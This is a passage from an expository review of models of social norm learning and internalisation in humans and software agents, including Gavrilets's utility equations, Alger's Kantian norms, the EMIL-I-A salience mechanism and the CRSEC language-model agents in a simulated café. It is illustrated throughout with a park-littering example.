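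Observers may still disagree even if they are less dogmatic about the enforcement rate and learn it too. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied two people who see the same public signals but are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. They proved that wherever certainty about the signals would bring agreement, some vanishingly small amount of doubt can leave the two with significantly different beliefs forever, because both can learn how often a signal occurs and still disagree about what it means.

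Whether two people's conclusions drift apart depends on how much probability they give to extreme signal rates. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, an inspector who finds nuclear residue at three sites suspects a weapons programme, but would suspect the detector if residue turned up in every building. Similarly, if a man in a park yells at everyone, his yelling at litterers is no longer evidence of a norm against littering. The theorem has limited practical force because two people can agree closely for a long time before they drift apart, and most visitors don't spend that long in a park.

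Experiments with people give a stronger reason for doubt. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) showed participants an authority in an imaginary society who harshly punished the same unfamiliar act on four consecutive days. For one society, half the participants already thought the act was wrong, and the other half were unsure but believed that the authority cared about justice. After the four punishments, the two halves' average beliefs about the act were almost identical.

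In the other society, half thought the act was wrong, half thought it was harmless, and nobody knew much about the authority. After the same four punishments, the two groups' average beliefs about the act were still two points apart on a seven-point scale, and they now also disagreed about the authority by about 1.7 points. Those who thought the act harmless could explain the punishments by concluding that the authority was unjust. Radkani and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which every observer updates rationally. So differences in priors fade only if they don't also change how each agent interprets the evidence. In the park, visitors who think the man by the fountain is a crank may learn nothing about litter no matter how often he yells at them.

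### When there is no single set of norms

Cranefield's observers and Oldenburg and Tan's both assume that any norm applies across the whole society. Suppose that visitors by the fountain scold 30% of litterers and visitors by the gate only 2%. An observer who watches both places equally will see about 16% of litterers scolded. That is above one in nine, so she will become nearly certain that the whole park has the norm. If she spends only a quarter of her time by the fountain, she will see a rate of about 9% and become nearly certain that it doesn't. In both cases she is wrong about one end of the park, and more evidence makes her more confident.

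She could avoid the mistake by including "only people by the fountain would object" among her hypotheses. Oldenburg and Tan's agents can learn that a rule binds cleaners and not farmers, because their candidate rules mention roles and the roles are visible. An agent can't learn that a rule is limited to a subgroup it can't recognise.

People can learn how widely a rule applies from very little evidence. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an imaginary island with two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Members of both groups wore ribbons, but all four of the rule-breakers that participants saw came from one group. If the rule applied to everyone and that group made up 20% of the island, the chance of drawing all four from it would be about 0.16%. If the group made up 80%, the chance would be about 41%, so the sample would give little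 reason to think the rule applied only to that group.

Participants took group size into account, extending the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the rule-breakers came from the 20% group and 48% of the time when they came from the 80% group. Children aged seven and eight also did this, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone. But at odds of 625 to 1, almost nobody should have extended the rule beyond the small group. Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children favoured rules for everyone more than an unbiased Bayesian would. The assumption of one shared norm system may therefore be a fair description of how people start out, even where it leads them to the wrong conclusion.

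### Evidence that agents select or create

Oldenburg and Tan's agents can see everything everyone does, but people have to choose whom to watch. *A rational framework for group-based selective social learning* (2025) reports three experiments in which people considered group identity when making this choice. This can be sensible, but a visitor who learns only from people like herself will mostly learn the norms of those people.

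An agent's own conduct also affects what it learns. Suppose a visitor wrongly believes that the park has no norm against littering. If she drops five wrappers and bystanders scold 30% of offences, she has an 83% chance of being scolded at least once. A visitor who wrongly believes that there *is* a norm takes her wrappers to the bin and never tests her belief. Unless others litter in front of her, she could keep believing it for years. An agent that redraws its norms at random has some protection against this, because if it gives a norm a probability of 0.9, it will ignore the norm in a tenth of its draws and can then see whether anyone objects.

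Agents can also misread one another's actions. An observer who sees a visitor use the bin has to judge how much this reflects the visitor's beliefs about the norm and how much it reflects a taste for tidiness. Economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which people learn from others' actions without knowing their tastes. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) showed in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that people in this situation learn the truth if they are right about how tastes are distributed, but that even slight misperceptions of that distribution can severely distort what they learn in the long run.

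Oldenburg and Tan's last experiment puts three learners together with no experienced agents and no existing norms. There are 68 candidate rules, each with a probability of 0.05, so an agent that draws its norms at random starts out obeying three or four of them. The others see it comply, assume that it knows the norms for certain, and raise their own probabilities for those rules, which makes them more likely to draw the same ones. The first agent then takes their compliance as independent confirmation.

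The agents converged on shared norms in this way. One of the most common was useful because it required egalitarians to clean the river. But in about 6 of the 13 runs, the agents also came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. A newcomer who inferred this rule would be right about what the others do and what they believe the norm is, even though no agent had wanted the rule or would have punished anyone for breaking it.

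## Weighing the personal norm against what others do and expect

An agent may infer that its own norm matches neither what the people around it do nor what they approve of. It could then compromise. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) gives equations for how such an agent would act and how its norm and beliefs would change afterwards. Gavrilets wanted to predict how people behave, but a designer could give the same equations to a software agent.

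An action in this model is an amount, such as the minutes a visitor spends each week picking up litter in the park. The agent has several amounts to compare it with:

- y is its personal norm, the amount it thinks is right.
- ỹ is its normative expectation, the amount it believes its peers think is right, on average.
- x̃ is its empirical expectation, the amount it believes its peers will do, on average.
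- G is a standard that an outside authority promotes, for example on a sign at the park gate.

The agent chooses the action x that maximises its utility:

$$u = \pi(x,\tilde{x}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_1(x-y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}A_2(x-\tilde{y})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}A_3(x-\tilde{x})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}A_4(x-G)^2$$

Here π is the material payoff, which can depend on what the others do. The A₁ term is the discomfort of acting against one's own norm, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. The A₂ term is the disapproval or punishment the agent expects from its peers, and the A₃ term is the discomfort of behaving differently from them, even if they don't mind. The A₄ term is the penalty for ignoring the authority. Each agent has its own values of A, so two agents with identical norms and beliefs may still act differently.

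Each penalty grows with the square of the distance from a standard, so missing one by ten minutes is four times as bad as missing it by five. This is why the agent compromises between the standards. If the penalties grew in proportion to the distance, it would usually do best by meeting one standard exactly and missing the others.

### One round in the park

Gavrilets mostly considers games in which the payoff from a little more effort is linear:

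$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x} = D_0 - D_1\tilde{x} - D_2x$$

D₀ is the gain from the first bit of effort, D₁ is how much the others' efforts reduce that gain, and D₂ is how much the agent's own effort reduces it. The best action is then a weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

$$x = \max(0,\; B_0 + B_1y + B_2\tilde{y} + B_3\tilde{x} + B_4G)$$

The weights, which Gavrilets derives in a supplement, are B₀ = D₀/S, B₁ = A₁/S, B₂ = A₂/S, B₃ = (A₃ − D₁)/S and B₄ = A₄/S, where S = D₂ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄.

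Consider a visitor for whom 24 minutes of picking up litter would be best if she thought only of her own benefit and effort. She thinks 14 minutes is right, believes the other regulars think 18 is right, and expects them to do 22. There is no authority, and the others' efforts don't affect how much she gains from her own (D₁ = 0). If she gives these four numbers weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, she will spend

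0.1 × 24 + 0.4 × 14 + 0.1 × 18 + 0.4 × 22 = 18.6 minutes.

This is more than she thinks is right and less than she expects of the others. (B₀ in the formula is 2.4, the payoff optimum already multiplied by its weight.)

Some norms don't allow a compromise, because an agent must either shout at a stranger or stay silent. The weights can still settle a yes-or-no choice like this if the agent takes whichever option is closer to the weighted sum. If shouting counts as 1 and silence as 0, and only her personal norm favours shouting, the sum is 0.4 and she stays silent. So the model resolves the conflict that the Otago architecture left open, although someone still has to choose the weights.

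### How the norm and the beliefs change

After acting, the agent sees its peers' average action, X, and revises its norm and both of its expectations:

$$y' = y + C_{11}(x-y) + C_{12}(X-y) + C_{13}(G-y)$$

$$\tilde{y}' = \tilde{y} + C_{21}(y-\tilde{y}) + C_{22}(X-\tilde{y}) + C_{23}(G-\tilde{y})$$

$$\tilde{x}' = \tilde{x} + C_{31}(\tilde{y}-\tilde{x}) + C_{32}(X-\tilde{x}) + C_{33}(G-\tilde{x})$$

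Each C is the fraction of a gap that the agent closes in one round. The first term in each equation comes from the agent's own thinking. In the first equation, it represents cognitive dissonance again, but now the agent adjusts its norm to justify what it has just done. In the second, it represents *social projection*, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. In the third, it represents what Gavrilets calls a logic constraint. If the agent believes that people think 18 minutes is right, it should expect them to do something close to 18.

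The terms with X represent the influence of what the agent sees. This influence is learning about others in the two expectations and conformity in the personal norm. The terms with G pull all three towards the authority's standard.

Suppose the visitor sees the others spend 20 minutes on average, and that she closes 20% of each gap in the first column of terms and 10% of each gap in the second. Her personal norm becomes 14 + 0.2 × (18.6 − 14) + 0.1 × (20 − 14) = 15.52 minutes. If the others keep averaging 20, because one newcomer hardly affects a large group, her numbers develop like this:

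| Minutes per week | At the start | After one round | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | 14 | 15.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Normative expectation | 18 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| Empirical expectation | 22 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Action | 18.6 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

In the first round, her belief about what others think is right becomes less accurate, falling from 18 to 17.4. The others' 20 minutes raise it, but her own norm of 14 lowers it more. The error shrinks later because her own norm rises.

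### Why the starting point stops mattering

The long-run column would be the same if the visitor had arrived thinking that 0 or 40 minutes was right. Her starting norm affects only how she reaches those values. She settles slightly above the others' 20 minutes only because her payoff optimum is 24. If it were also 20, all four of her numbers would end up at exactly 20.

The same holds when everybody is revising their norms at once. For each agent, Gavrilets defines θ = D₀/(D₁ + D₂), which is the action that would be best for its payoff if it expected everyone else to do the same. If there is no authority and all agents have the same θ, then in the long run

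$$x = y = \tilde{y} = \tilde{x} = \theta$$

for every agent (or zero, if θ is negative). The agents may differ in how much they mind disapproval or how readily they conform, but they still end up with the same norm, and it's the one that suits their material interests.

If the payoffs differ, the group's average action is approximately the average of the θs, and individual differences last:

$$x \approx X + \eta(\theta - \bar{\theta}), \qquad y \approx X + \alpha_1\eta(\theta - \bar{\theta})$$

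$$\tilde{y} \approx X + \alpha_1\alpha_2\eta(\theta - \bar{\theta}), \qquad \tilde{x} \approx X + \alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3\eta(\theta - \bar{\theta})$$

The factor η combines an agent's weights. Each α is the share of an agent's updating that comes from the first term in the corresponding equation. For the visitor, this share is two thirds. Since each α is below 1, variation should be largest in actions, then in personal norms, then in beliefs about others' norms, and smallest in beliefs about others' actions. Payoffs affect what agents do directly and what they think only indirectly, while all agents see roughly the same average behaviour.

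Gavrilets checked this in simulations of a coordination game with 100 agents, whose θs averaged 1. All started with norms and beliefs between 0 and 0.1. The averages rose to about 1, and the variation came out in the predicted order. Giving the normative terms more weight made the agents more alike but slower to settle.

In this model, early experience alone doesn't keep agents' values different. Two visitors who grew up with opposite views on litter will come to agree if they share a park and have the same payoffs. Revising norms very slowly, as the participants in Batzke and Ernst's experiment seemed to do, only delays the agreement.

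The strength of this argument depends on the assumption that payoffs are fixed while personal norms are not. In the coordination game, θ is each agent's preferred action. If a strict upbringing has given someone a lasting taste for tidiness, the equations don't determine whether a modeller should enter it as y, in which case it would fade, or as part of θ, in which case it would be permanent.

Some people may never revise their norms, which Gavrilets models by setting the coefficients for those revisions to zero. If the visitor never changed her norm of 14 minutes, she would settle at about 16.5 minutes of picking up litter. She would still believe that the others do about 17 minutes, despite seeing them do 20 every week, because she would keep projecting her norm onto them. A Bayesian observer would correct that mistake, but in these equations projection stays equally strong however much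 evidence the agent has.

### What opinion models leave out

Gavrilets adapted the updating equations from models of opinion dynamics. In the classic version by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of other people's opinions. Such models usually ignore material payoffs and assume that people know one another's opinions exactly. Gavrilets's agents see only one another's actions and have to guess the opinions behind them.

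The review *Modelling social norms* describes two intermediate models that help show which assumption makes a group's starting point stop affecting where it ends up. In one, by Kuran and Sandholm, people want both to coordinate with others and to follow their own preferences, and their preferences drift towards what they do. Everyone ends up at the average of the group's initial preferences. So if one park's visitors begin with an average norm of 14 minutes and another's with 20, the two parks' norms will stay different as long as their visitors don't mix.

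In the other model, by Calabuig and colleagues, each person also has a fixed payoff optimum, and the group's average moves to the average of those optima wherever it began. *Modelling social norms* also reports that Acharya and colleagues gave agents a lasting penalty for departing from their *initial* norm. Such a penalty is one way to give early experience a permanent influence, though even with it, stronger conformity moves people further from where they started.

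Gavrilets's model has a single long-run outcome partly because it is smooth and linear throughout. The review discusses older threshold models, in which each person adopts a behaviour once enough others have. These models can have several stable outcomes, so a population can get stuck with a norm it doesn't prefer, and a small change can suddenly shift it to a different norm. Gavrilets acknowledges that yes-or-no beliefs or a different utility function could change the results, and that the analysis covers one constant group under fixed rules.

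### When an authority's message backfires

An authority changes the outcome because its standard, G, is another value that stays fixed whatever the agents do. If there are no material payoffs, every agent's action, norm and beliefs end up at exactly G. In the coordination game, Gavrilets had an authority ask agents to double their effort from 1 to 2. Their beliefs about others' actions moved closest to 2, while their own actions moved least.

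A message that others are taking less can be counterproductive. In a common-pool game, people take from a shared resource, such as the fish in a pond, and each person's extra effort is worth less the more the others take. D₁ is therefore positive, and it grows with the size of the group. The weight on the empirical expectation, (A₃ − D₁)/S, can then be negative, which means the agent takes more when it expects others to take less.

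The following example uses the average payoffs from Gavrilets's simulations, treats effort as hours of fishing, and gives all the normative terms and all the updating terms equal strength. Twenty people share a pond. With no authority, each fishes for 51 minutes a day, although the group would do best at 27. D₁ is 9.5 and the weight on the empirical expectation is −1.7, so someone who expects the others to fish six minutes less will fish about ten minutes more. Suppose an authority then puts up a sign to ask everyone to stop after 30 minutes. In the long run, people think 48 minutes is right, expect others to fish for 44, and fish for 57 themselves.

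The agents' personal norms have moved slightly toward what the authority wanted, but their behaviour has moved away from it. In Gavrilets's simulations of this game, an authority that promoted restraint also made agents take more. The same reversal could occur in two other games, one about contributing to a public good and one about overusing a commons. In both, the others' efforts reduce the value of an agent's own effort in proportion to group size. In most of the other games, agents moved the way the authority wanted.

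The sign backfires only if people keep believing it indefinitely. They watch one another fish for 57 minutes a day and still expect 44, because the message influences their beliefs just as strongly in every round. If the sign carried the same penalty but didn't affect anyone's norms or beliefs, each person would fish for about 50 minutes, a little less than with no sign. So the prediction seems most plausible for a new campaign or where people can't easily see what others take, and much less plausible for twenty people around one pond.

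### When the weights change too

The weights in Gavrilets's model are fixed, but how much people care about fitting in may depend on the situation. Charalambous (2026), in *Regret, uncertainty, and bounded rationality in norm-driven decisions*, kept the personal norm and the two expectations but let their weights vary in a simulation of people deciding whether to get vaccinated. An agent that feels safe and sure of itself gives all its weight to its personal norm. If its fear and lack of confidence are both 0.5, and its neighbours are steady and unanimous, it gives about 15% of the weight to its personal norm and about 35% to each expectation. If the neighbours are evenly split, the agent ignores them and divides its weight equally between its norm and its payoff. Charalambous presents these formulas as a hypothesis about how the influences combine and did not fit them to measurements.

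Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, let the preferences themselves evolve. Their agents meet in pairs, like neighbours whose shared driveway is blocked by snow. Clearing it costs c in total, and each neighbour gains b if it gets cleared. Each agent chooses whether to help and also states whether helping is right. Its utility is

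$$(1-\psi)\times\text{payoff} + \psi\,[(1-\tau)\times\text{coherence} + \tau\times\text{conformity}]$$

Coherence is 1 if the agent's stated belief matches its own action and 0 otherwise. Conformity is 1 if the agent's stated belief matches the partner's stated belief or, in another version, the partner's action. ψ is the weight the agent gives to norms, and τ is how much it favors conformity over coherence.

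Even with fixed weights, the starting point can matter here. For b = 1.5, c = 1, ψ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, there are two stable states. In one, everybody says helping is right and helps 62.5% of the time. In the other, everybody says it isn't and helps 37.5% of the time. Agents who cared only about payoffs would help half the time. The payoffs are the same in both states, so a society's early beliefs can last. This differs from Gavrilets's model because the belief is either yes or no and agents gain by stating the same one as everyone else.

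When agents can also copy one another's weights, there are more stable states, and a uniform population can split in two. In one set of simulations with b = 1.5 and c = 1, about 65% of agents ended up almost always helping, saying that helping was right, and giving nearly all their weight to norms and almost none to conformity. About a third almost never helped and cared only about payoffs. This group's stated beliefs were mixed because those beliefs no longer affected their utility.

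The size of the split follows from agents' tendency to imitate others with higher total utility, which includes the satisfaction of living up to their beliefs. A consistent helper gets a utility of 1 whatever happens to the snow. A payoff-seeker gets 1.5 when it meets a helper and nothing otherwise. When two thirds of the population are helpers, a payoff-seeker also averages 1, so neither group has a reason to copy the other.

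The result depends on people choosing what to care about by comparing satisfaction in this way, which seems doubtful. The stated beliefs are also public declarations, which may differ from personal norms. Still, the model offers an explanation for lasting differences in values that doesn't require differences in payoffs or upbringing.

Zimmaro and colleagues use it to study *cultural tightness*, the degree to which people share a belief and act on it. They found that worse material conditions can make a society both tighter and more likely to split into groups. In Gavrilets's model, by contrast, stronger concern for norms only makes people more alike.

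### A personal norm that comes from reasoning

None of these models explains why an agent thinks 14 minutes is right. In *Norms and norm change*, Alger (2025) derives the personal norm by asking which action would be best for the agent if everybody took it, a question inspired by Immanuel Kant's ethics. Suppose N people each decide whether to do something that costs them c and gives every member of the group, including themselves, a benefit of B. If everyone did it, each would gain NB − c. The personal norm is therefore to do it if the agent believes NB is greater than c, and otherwise not to.

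For example, suppose that twenty people regularly use a park, that walking to the bin lowers a person's utility by 1, and that each binned wrapper raises everyone's utility by 0.1. If everyone uses the bin, each person gains 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1. All twenty will think that using the bin is right, though each would be better off dropping their own wrapper.

Whether they act on it depends on three preferences. The Kantian concern, γ, is how much an agent minds falling short of its norm. The others are α, how much it dislikes making a sacrifice that others don't make, and β, how much it dislikes leaving the sacrifice to them. If α + β is positive, the agent uses the bin when it believes that the share of others who do so is at least

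$$\tilde{s} = \frac{(1+\alpha)c - B - \gamma(NB - c)}{(\alpha+\beta)c}$$

With all three preferences at 0.5, the threshold is 90%. Raising γ to 1 lowers the threshold to 40%, and at 1.4 the agent uses the bin even if nobody else does. If γ stays at 0.5 but β falls to 0.3, the threshold exceeds 100% and the agent never uses the bin.

People can therefore all agree on what is right and still mostly not do it. Alger calculated outcomes for a group of 95, using preferences estimated for real people in an experiment. With c = 1 and B = 0.05, everyone's norm was to contribute, but only 14 did. With B = 0.15, 68 did.

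In Gavrilets's model, a personal norm gradually follows behaviour, whereas in Alger's it depends only on what the agent believes about costs and benefits. A norm in Alger's model therefore doesn't erode when everyone else litters, but it can reverse as soon as the agent learns something new. Agents with different experience can hold different norms for as long as they hold different beliefs about the consequences. Two agents who agree about the consequences must also agree about what is right, so the model can't represent disagreements about values that no fact would settle.

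Alger's model also omits disapproval, and Alger regards the model as a complement to those that include disapproval. In *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change* (2024), Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee had already combined material payoffs, personal norms, peer disapproval, conformity and obedience to authority in one model.

Alger considers a case in which nobody contributes because everyone underestimates the benefit, and then some people learn the truth. Contributions start only if at least one of them has a strong enough Kantian concern to go first. In the January 2026 revision, Alger calls such people leaders, and describes those with weak Kantian concerns but a strong dislike of inequality as followers. Alger suggests that this may be how smoking indoors became rare even at private parties. As evidence about second-hand smoke accumulated, some smokers began to step outside,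 sometimes in freezing weather, and others joined them out of solidarity.

Some of the followers may never have heard the evidence. They go outside to smoke because others do, while still thinking there is nothing wrong with smoking indoors. In the model, they can continue like this indefinitely.

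## Taking the group's norm as one's own

A smoker who steps outside only because others do will probably smoke indoors when he is alone in the house. If he has internalised the norm, and so believes that smoking indoors is wrong, he will go outside even then. Some researchers think a well-functioning agent should internalise at least some of the group norms it infers. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, include internalisation in their concept of a norm. Other agents enforce a norm through sanctions until an agent internalises it, and from then on the agent mostly enforces it on itself. Neumann (2010), in *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes norms from coercion by internalisation.

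The main practical argument for internalisation is that nobody can watch everything. An agent that complies only to avoid punishment can litter whenever it is alone, but one that has internalised the norm still uses the bin. Internalisation also saves effort. A driver who automatically stops at red lights doesn't have to work out each time whether a policeman might be nearby, and nobody has to scold agents that already comply.

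But a group may have to pay in advance for its members to internalise a norm. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) treats internalisation as an investment in changing members' preferences through parents, schools and peers. This turns some members into "acolytes", who behave prosocially, and leaves the rest as "opportunists". Internalisation therefore saves the group money only if teaching the acolytes costs less than the policing it replaces.

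### From belief to habit

The most detailed account of how a software agent could internalise a norm comes from the EMIL project (short for "Emergence in the Loop"). According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), the project's original architecture, EMIL-A, has modules for recognising, adopting, complying with and enforcing norms. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) added an internalisation module to form EMIL-I-A.

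Suppose a visitor to the park sees a stranger shout at a litterer. In EMIL-I-A's terms, she can form the beliefs that there is a norm against littering, that it applies to her, and that offenders get punished. She needs the first two beliefs to comply, but beliefs lead her to act only by producing a goal. At first this goal is conditional, because she wants to use the bin only as long as she expects to be punished for littering. She then compares this goal with her other goals, such as catching a bus, and either uses the bin or litters.

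When she internalises the norm, she wants to use the bin simply because the norm exists, regardless of punishment. Eventually she may walk to the bin without deciding to, as a driver brakes at a red light.

An internalised norm of this kind still isn't quite a personal norm in the Otago sense, because the visitor's goal depends on her belief that the group has the norm. If she stopped believing this, she could lose the goal.

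Andrighetto and colleagues suggest five reasons why an agent might internalise a norm:

- The norm fits what the agent already believes and wants. For example, they think an antismoking campaign works better if it builds on existing norms about healthy living than if it tries to frighten people.
- Complying turns out to serve another of the agent's goals, as when someone gives up smoking and finds that food tastes better.
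- The norm settles urgent situations in which the agent has no time to think.
- The agent has weighed the costs and benefits many times and always reached the same decision.
- The norm is *salient*, meaning that it is visibly active and important in the group.

These are preliminary hypotheses, and the software uses only the last two. An agent internalises a norm once the norm's salience and the number of times the agent has repeated the calculation have both passed a threshold. In psychology, *How we learn social norms* proposes that people may add a new norm to their existing values, adopt it as what the majority does, or store it as a default for uncertain situations, but says it is still unclear how they represent the norm internally.

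### How an agent measures salience

An EMIL-I-A agent estimates salience from its own behaviour and from what it sees others do. Each event has a weight:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent breaks the norm | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| Another agent breaks the norm and goes unpunished | −0.66 |
| Someone punishes an offender without mentioning the norm | +0.33 |
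| Someone punishes an offender and explains the norm | +0.99 |
| Someone explains the norm without punishing anyone | +0.99 |

Suppose the visitor uses the bin, sees six others use it, and sees two people litter unpunished. The sum is 0.99 + 6 × 0.33 − 2 × 0.66 = 1.65, so the norm becomes more salient to her. The agent rescales the sum and adds it to a running total that stays between 0 and 1. The weights are a loose interpretation of the littering studies by Cialdini and colleagues, not direct measurements.

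An unpunished litterer lowers the norm's salience twice as much as someone who complies raises it. In a large crowd without punishments or messages, the norm therefore loses salience only if more than about a third of the people litter. A visitor who sits by the fountain, where a quarter of people litter, could internalise the norm, while a visitor by the gate, where half do, would not. Their different experiences would then give them different personal norms as well as different beliefs about the group.

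The visitor's own compliance also counts as much as three other people's. Even if she uses the bin only because she fears a scolding, doing so makes the norm more salient to her and brings her closer to internalising it. Cognitive dissonance has a similar effect in Gavrilets's equations.

Unlike the Otago agents, an EMIL-I-A agent remembers a norm even when full compliance leaves nobody to punish. Widespread compliance makes a norm more salient, so the norm can persist after the punishers are gone if few agents then violate it.

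### What happened when punishment stopped

Andrighetto and colleagues tested this with 100 agents that met in random pairs, played a prisoner's dilemma, and could then punish a partner that defected. Punishment took 1 unit from the punisher and 4 from the offender. Ten agents were educators, which held a norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it.

The other 90 were a varying mix of internalisers and strategic agents. The strategic agents knew nothing about norms and chose whatever had worked best for them in the past. An internaliser that hadn't yet internalised the norm cooperated only if it estimated its chance of punishment at above 30%.

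In one experiment, agents could punish only until step 600. Internalisers took around 600 steps to internalise the norm, so most had only just done so when punishment ended. Cooperation then remained stable in societies with many internalisers. In those with few, the strategic agents' unpunished defections made the norm less salient, and the internalisers went back to calculating, which now favoured defection. Societies with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments.

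Internalisers predictably kept following the norm for longer, since they were designed to ignore the chance of punishment while the norm stayed salient. How long they did so depended on how many other internalisers there were, which is a more informative result. They also saved less effort than the argument for internalisation implies, because they stopped weighing gains and losses but kept monitoring the norm's salience.

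Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a society made up entirely of internalisers is not ideal, because some agents have to keep calculating so that they can break a norm that no longer makes sense. If everyone complies automatically, no violations occur to make the norm less salient, so everyone continues to follow it.

In a later version of EMIL-I-A, agents also use salience to settle conflicts between norms, following the more salient one. They can make exceptions for emergencies, such as driving through a red light to let an ambulance pass. Onlookers count each exception as an unpunished violation, so frequent emergencies can weaken the norm. In another test of this version, 60 agents formed a ring in which conditions varied by location. Agents in different parts of the ring internalised different norms, and both norms persisted in the same society.

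### How a capacity to internalise could evolve

Designers can program agents to internalise norms, but in people the capacity presumably had to evolve, even though someone who complies when nobody is watching gives up an advantage. Gavrilets and Richerson studied this in 2017 with a simulation in which individuals chose whether to take part in collective actions, and free riders could be punished. According to a press release from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, some of these actions helped groups cope with nature, such as hunting or defence against predators, while others involved competing with other groups over things like territory.

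Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only participation. Intermediate levels of internalisation were usually the most common. In some cases, a few individuals made extreme sacrifices for their group, and others were completely immune to its norms.

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, explain part of this result by noting that internalisers cooperate anyway, so the group does not have to punish them. But they point out that punishment in the model could reach every defector, and that a fixed parameter set the pressure to internalise. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* adds that the model assumes individuals can already learn norms by reinforcement. It also suggests another route, in which people prefer partners who find sharing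 food rewarding in itself, because such partners are more reliable.

In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, half of all actions went unobserved. Internalisers did whatever most of their group did, even when it left them worse off. Cooperation and internalisers were both rare at first. Internalisers never took over, averaging between almost none and a third of the population. They raised cooperation most when they made up about 10% of the population, mainly by causing other agents to cooperate more.

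Internalisers had this effect partly because copying the majority pushes groups to extremes. A group in which 60% cooperate moves towards full cooperation, while one in which 40% cooperate moves towards none. Competition between groups then favours the cooperative one, so a society may need only a few internalisers. In a group where most people defect, however, internalisers reduce cooperation further.

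In the model of *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, societies that started out equal became cooperative but hierarchical. Individuals took the norm into account when choosing what to do, but reproduced according to their material payoffs. After producing a resource together, they fought in pairs over the shares.

### Internalising a norm through conversation

Communication in the EMIL simulations was limited to standard messages, whereas language-model agents can argue about a norm. In CRSEC, the architecture by Ren and colleagues that gives each agent a single database of personal norms, a norm goes through six steps:

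1. A few agents start as *norm entrepreneurs*, who want others to adopt their norms. A language model writes these norms from a description of the agent's character and scores their importance.
2. When an agent sees behaviour that conflicts with one of its active norms, it decides whether to speak up. Norm entrepreneurs do, but a shy agent may not.
3. The other agent reflects on the conversation and extracts any rule it contains, labels it as descriptive or injunctive, and scores it from 1 to 100. An agent that only watched writes down its thoughts about what it saw and looks for a rule in those.
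4. The agent stores the rule and checks it for errors, duplicates and conflicts. If the rule passes, it becomes active.
5. When the scores of an agent's active norms add up to more than a threshold, the agent groups the norms by theme and writes a more general norm for each group. The general norm gets a weighted average of their scores. If it passes the same checks, it replaces them.
6. The program reminds the agent of its active norms when it plans its day, and again when it turns the plan into actions.

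The fifth step is there because a long list of specific rules could restrict an agent more than necessary.

Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to run CRSEC five times in the café of Smallville, a simulated town. Each run took about a week and cost over $500. Ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, spent two simulated days there. Some of the ordinary agents liked to smoke in public, talk loudly or tip, and others preferred the opposite.

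Conflicts between agents increased at first and then almost vanished. By the end of the second day, all agents had adopted and were following norms against smoking indoors and being noisy in public. A norm of tipping also emerged in every run, but took longer. The ten agents had been evenly split on tipping, but two of the three norm entrepreneurs favoured it, and Ren and colleagues attribute the outcome to these entrepreneurs. A committed minority could determine which norm the rest inferred, as with the four punishers in the Otago park.

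The smoker mentioned earlier, whom Ren and colleagues call Carlos, changed his mind quickly. At 9:00 a.m., an agent sensitive to smoke told him about the harm it does. He apologised and put out his cigarette, but lit another twelve minutes later. A norm entrepreneur then told him that the café prohibited smoking, and by 9:17 the norm was active in his database.

Thirty people each followed one agent through its two days and rated its steps on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.63. Observation and the checks in step 4 received the lowest ratings, both around 5.1. The raters noticed that agents gave most norms an importance of 80 to 100. These importance scores therefore barely separate vital norms from trivial ones and would do little to help resolve a conflict between two norms.

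It's also unclear how far Carlos internalised the norm. A model trained on human writing has already learned that many people object to smoking indoors, and the program reminded him of the norm whenever he planned or acted. He might have gone back to smoking in the café if someone had deleted the norm from his database.

Later tests don't necessarily show whether an agent has taken a group's norm as its own. *ZenGen* (2026), a set of tests for language models, has a part called "norm internalization", whose tasks include recognising which norms apply, detecting violations, and reasoning about norms when cultures meet. A visitor who litters whenever she is alone hasn't adopted the norm against littering, but she could still do all of these tasks well.

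### Harmful and outdated norms

However, agents can internalise bad norms as easily as good ones. The internalisers in Odouard and colleagues' work learn to defect if most of their group defects. Ren and colleagues warn that harmful norms could arise among language-model agents too, and leave preventing them to future research.

Outdated norms can also persist. CRSEC can deactivate an active norm only by merging it into a more general one. If Carlos moved to a town that expected guests to smoke indoors with their hosts, the new norm would stay inactive because it conflicts with his old one.

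The EMIL researchers reply that internalisation can be reversible. Their agents keep monitoring salience, so if enough people break a norm unpunished, an agent starts calculating again and may drop it. This works for a norm that others are already abandoning, but salience measures how widely people follow and defend a norm, not whether it does any good. In the communities Bicchieri mentions, where families are expected to marry off their daughters at puberty, strong compliance and disapproval of violators would keep that norm highly salient, so an EMIL-I-A agent would have no reason to reconsider it.

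Making norms easier to drop also makes useful norms less stable. An agent that abandons a norm as soon as a few people break it will abandon a useful one when enforcement briefly fails, which internalisation was supposed to prevent.

### Three signs of real internalisation

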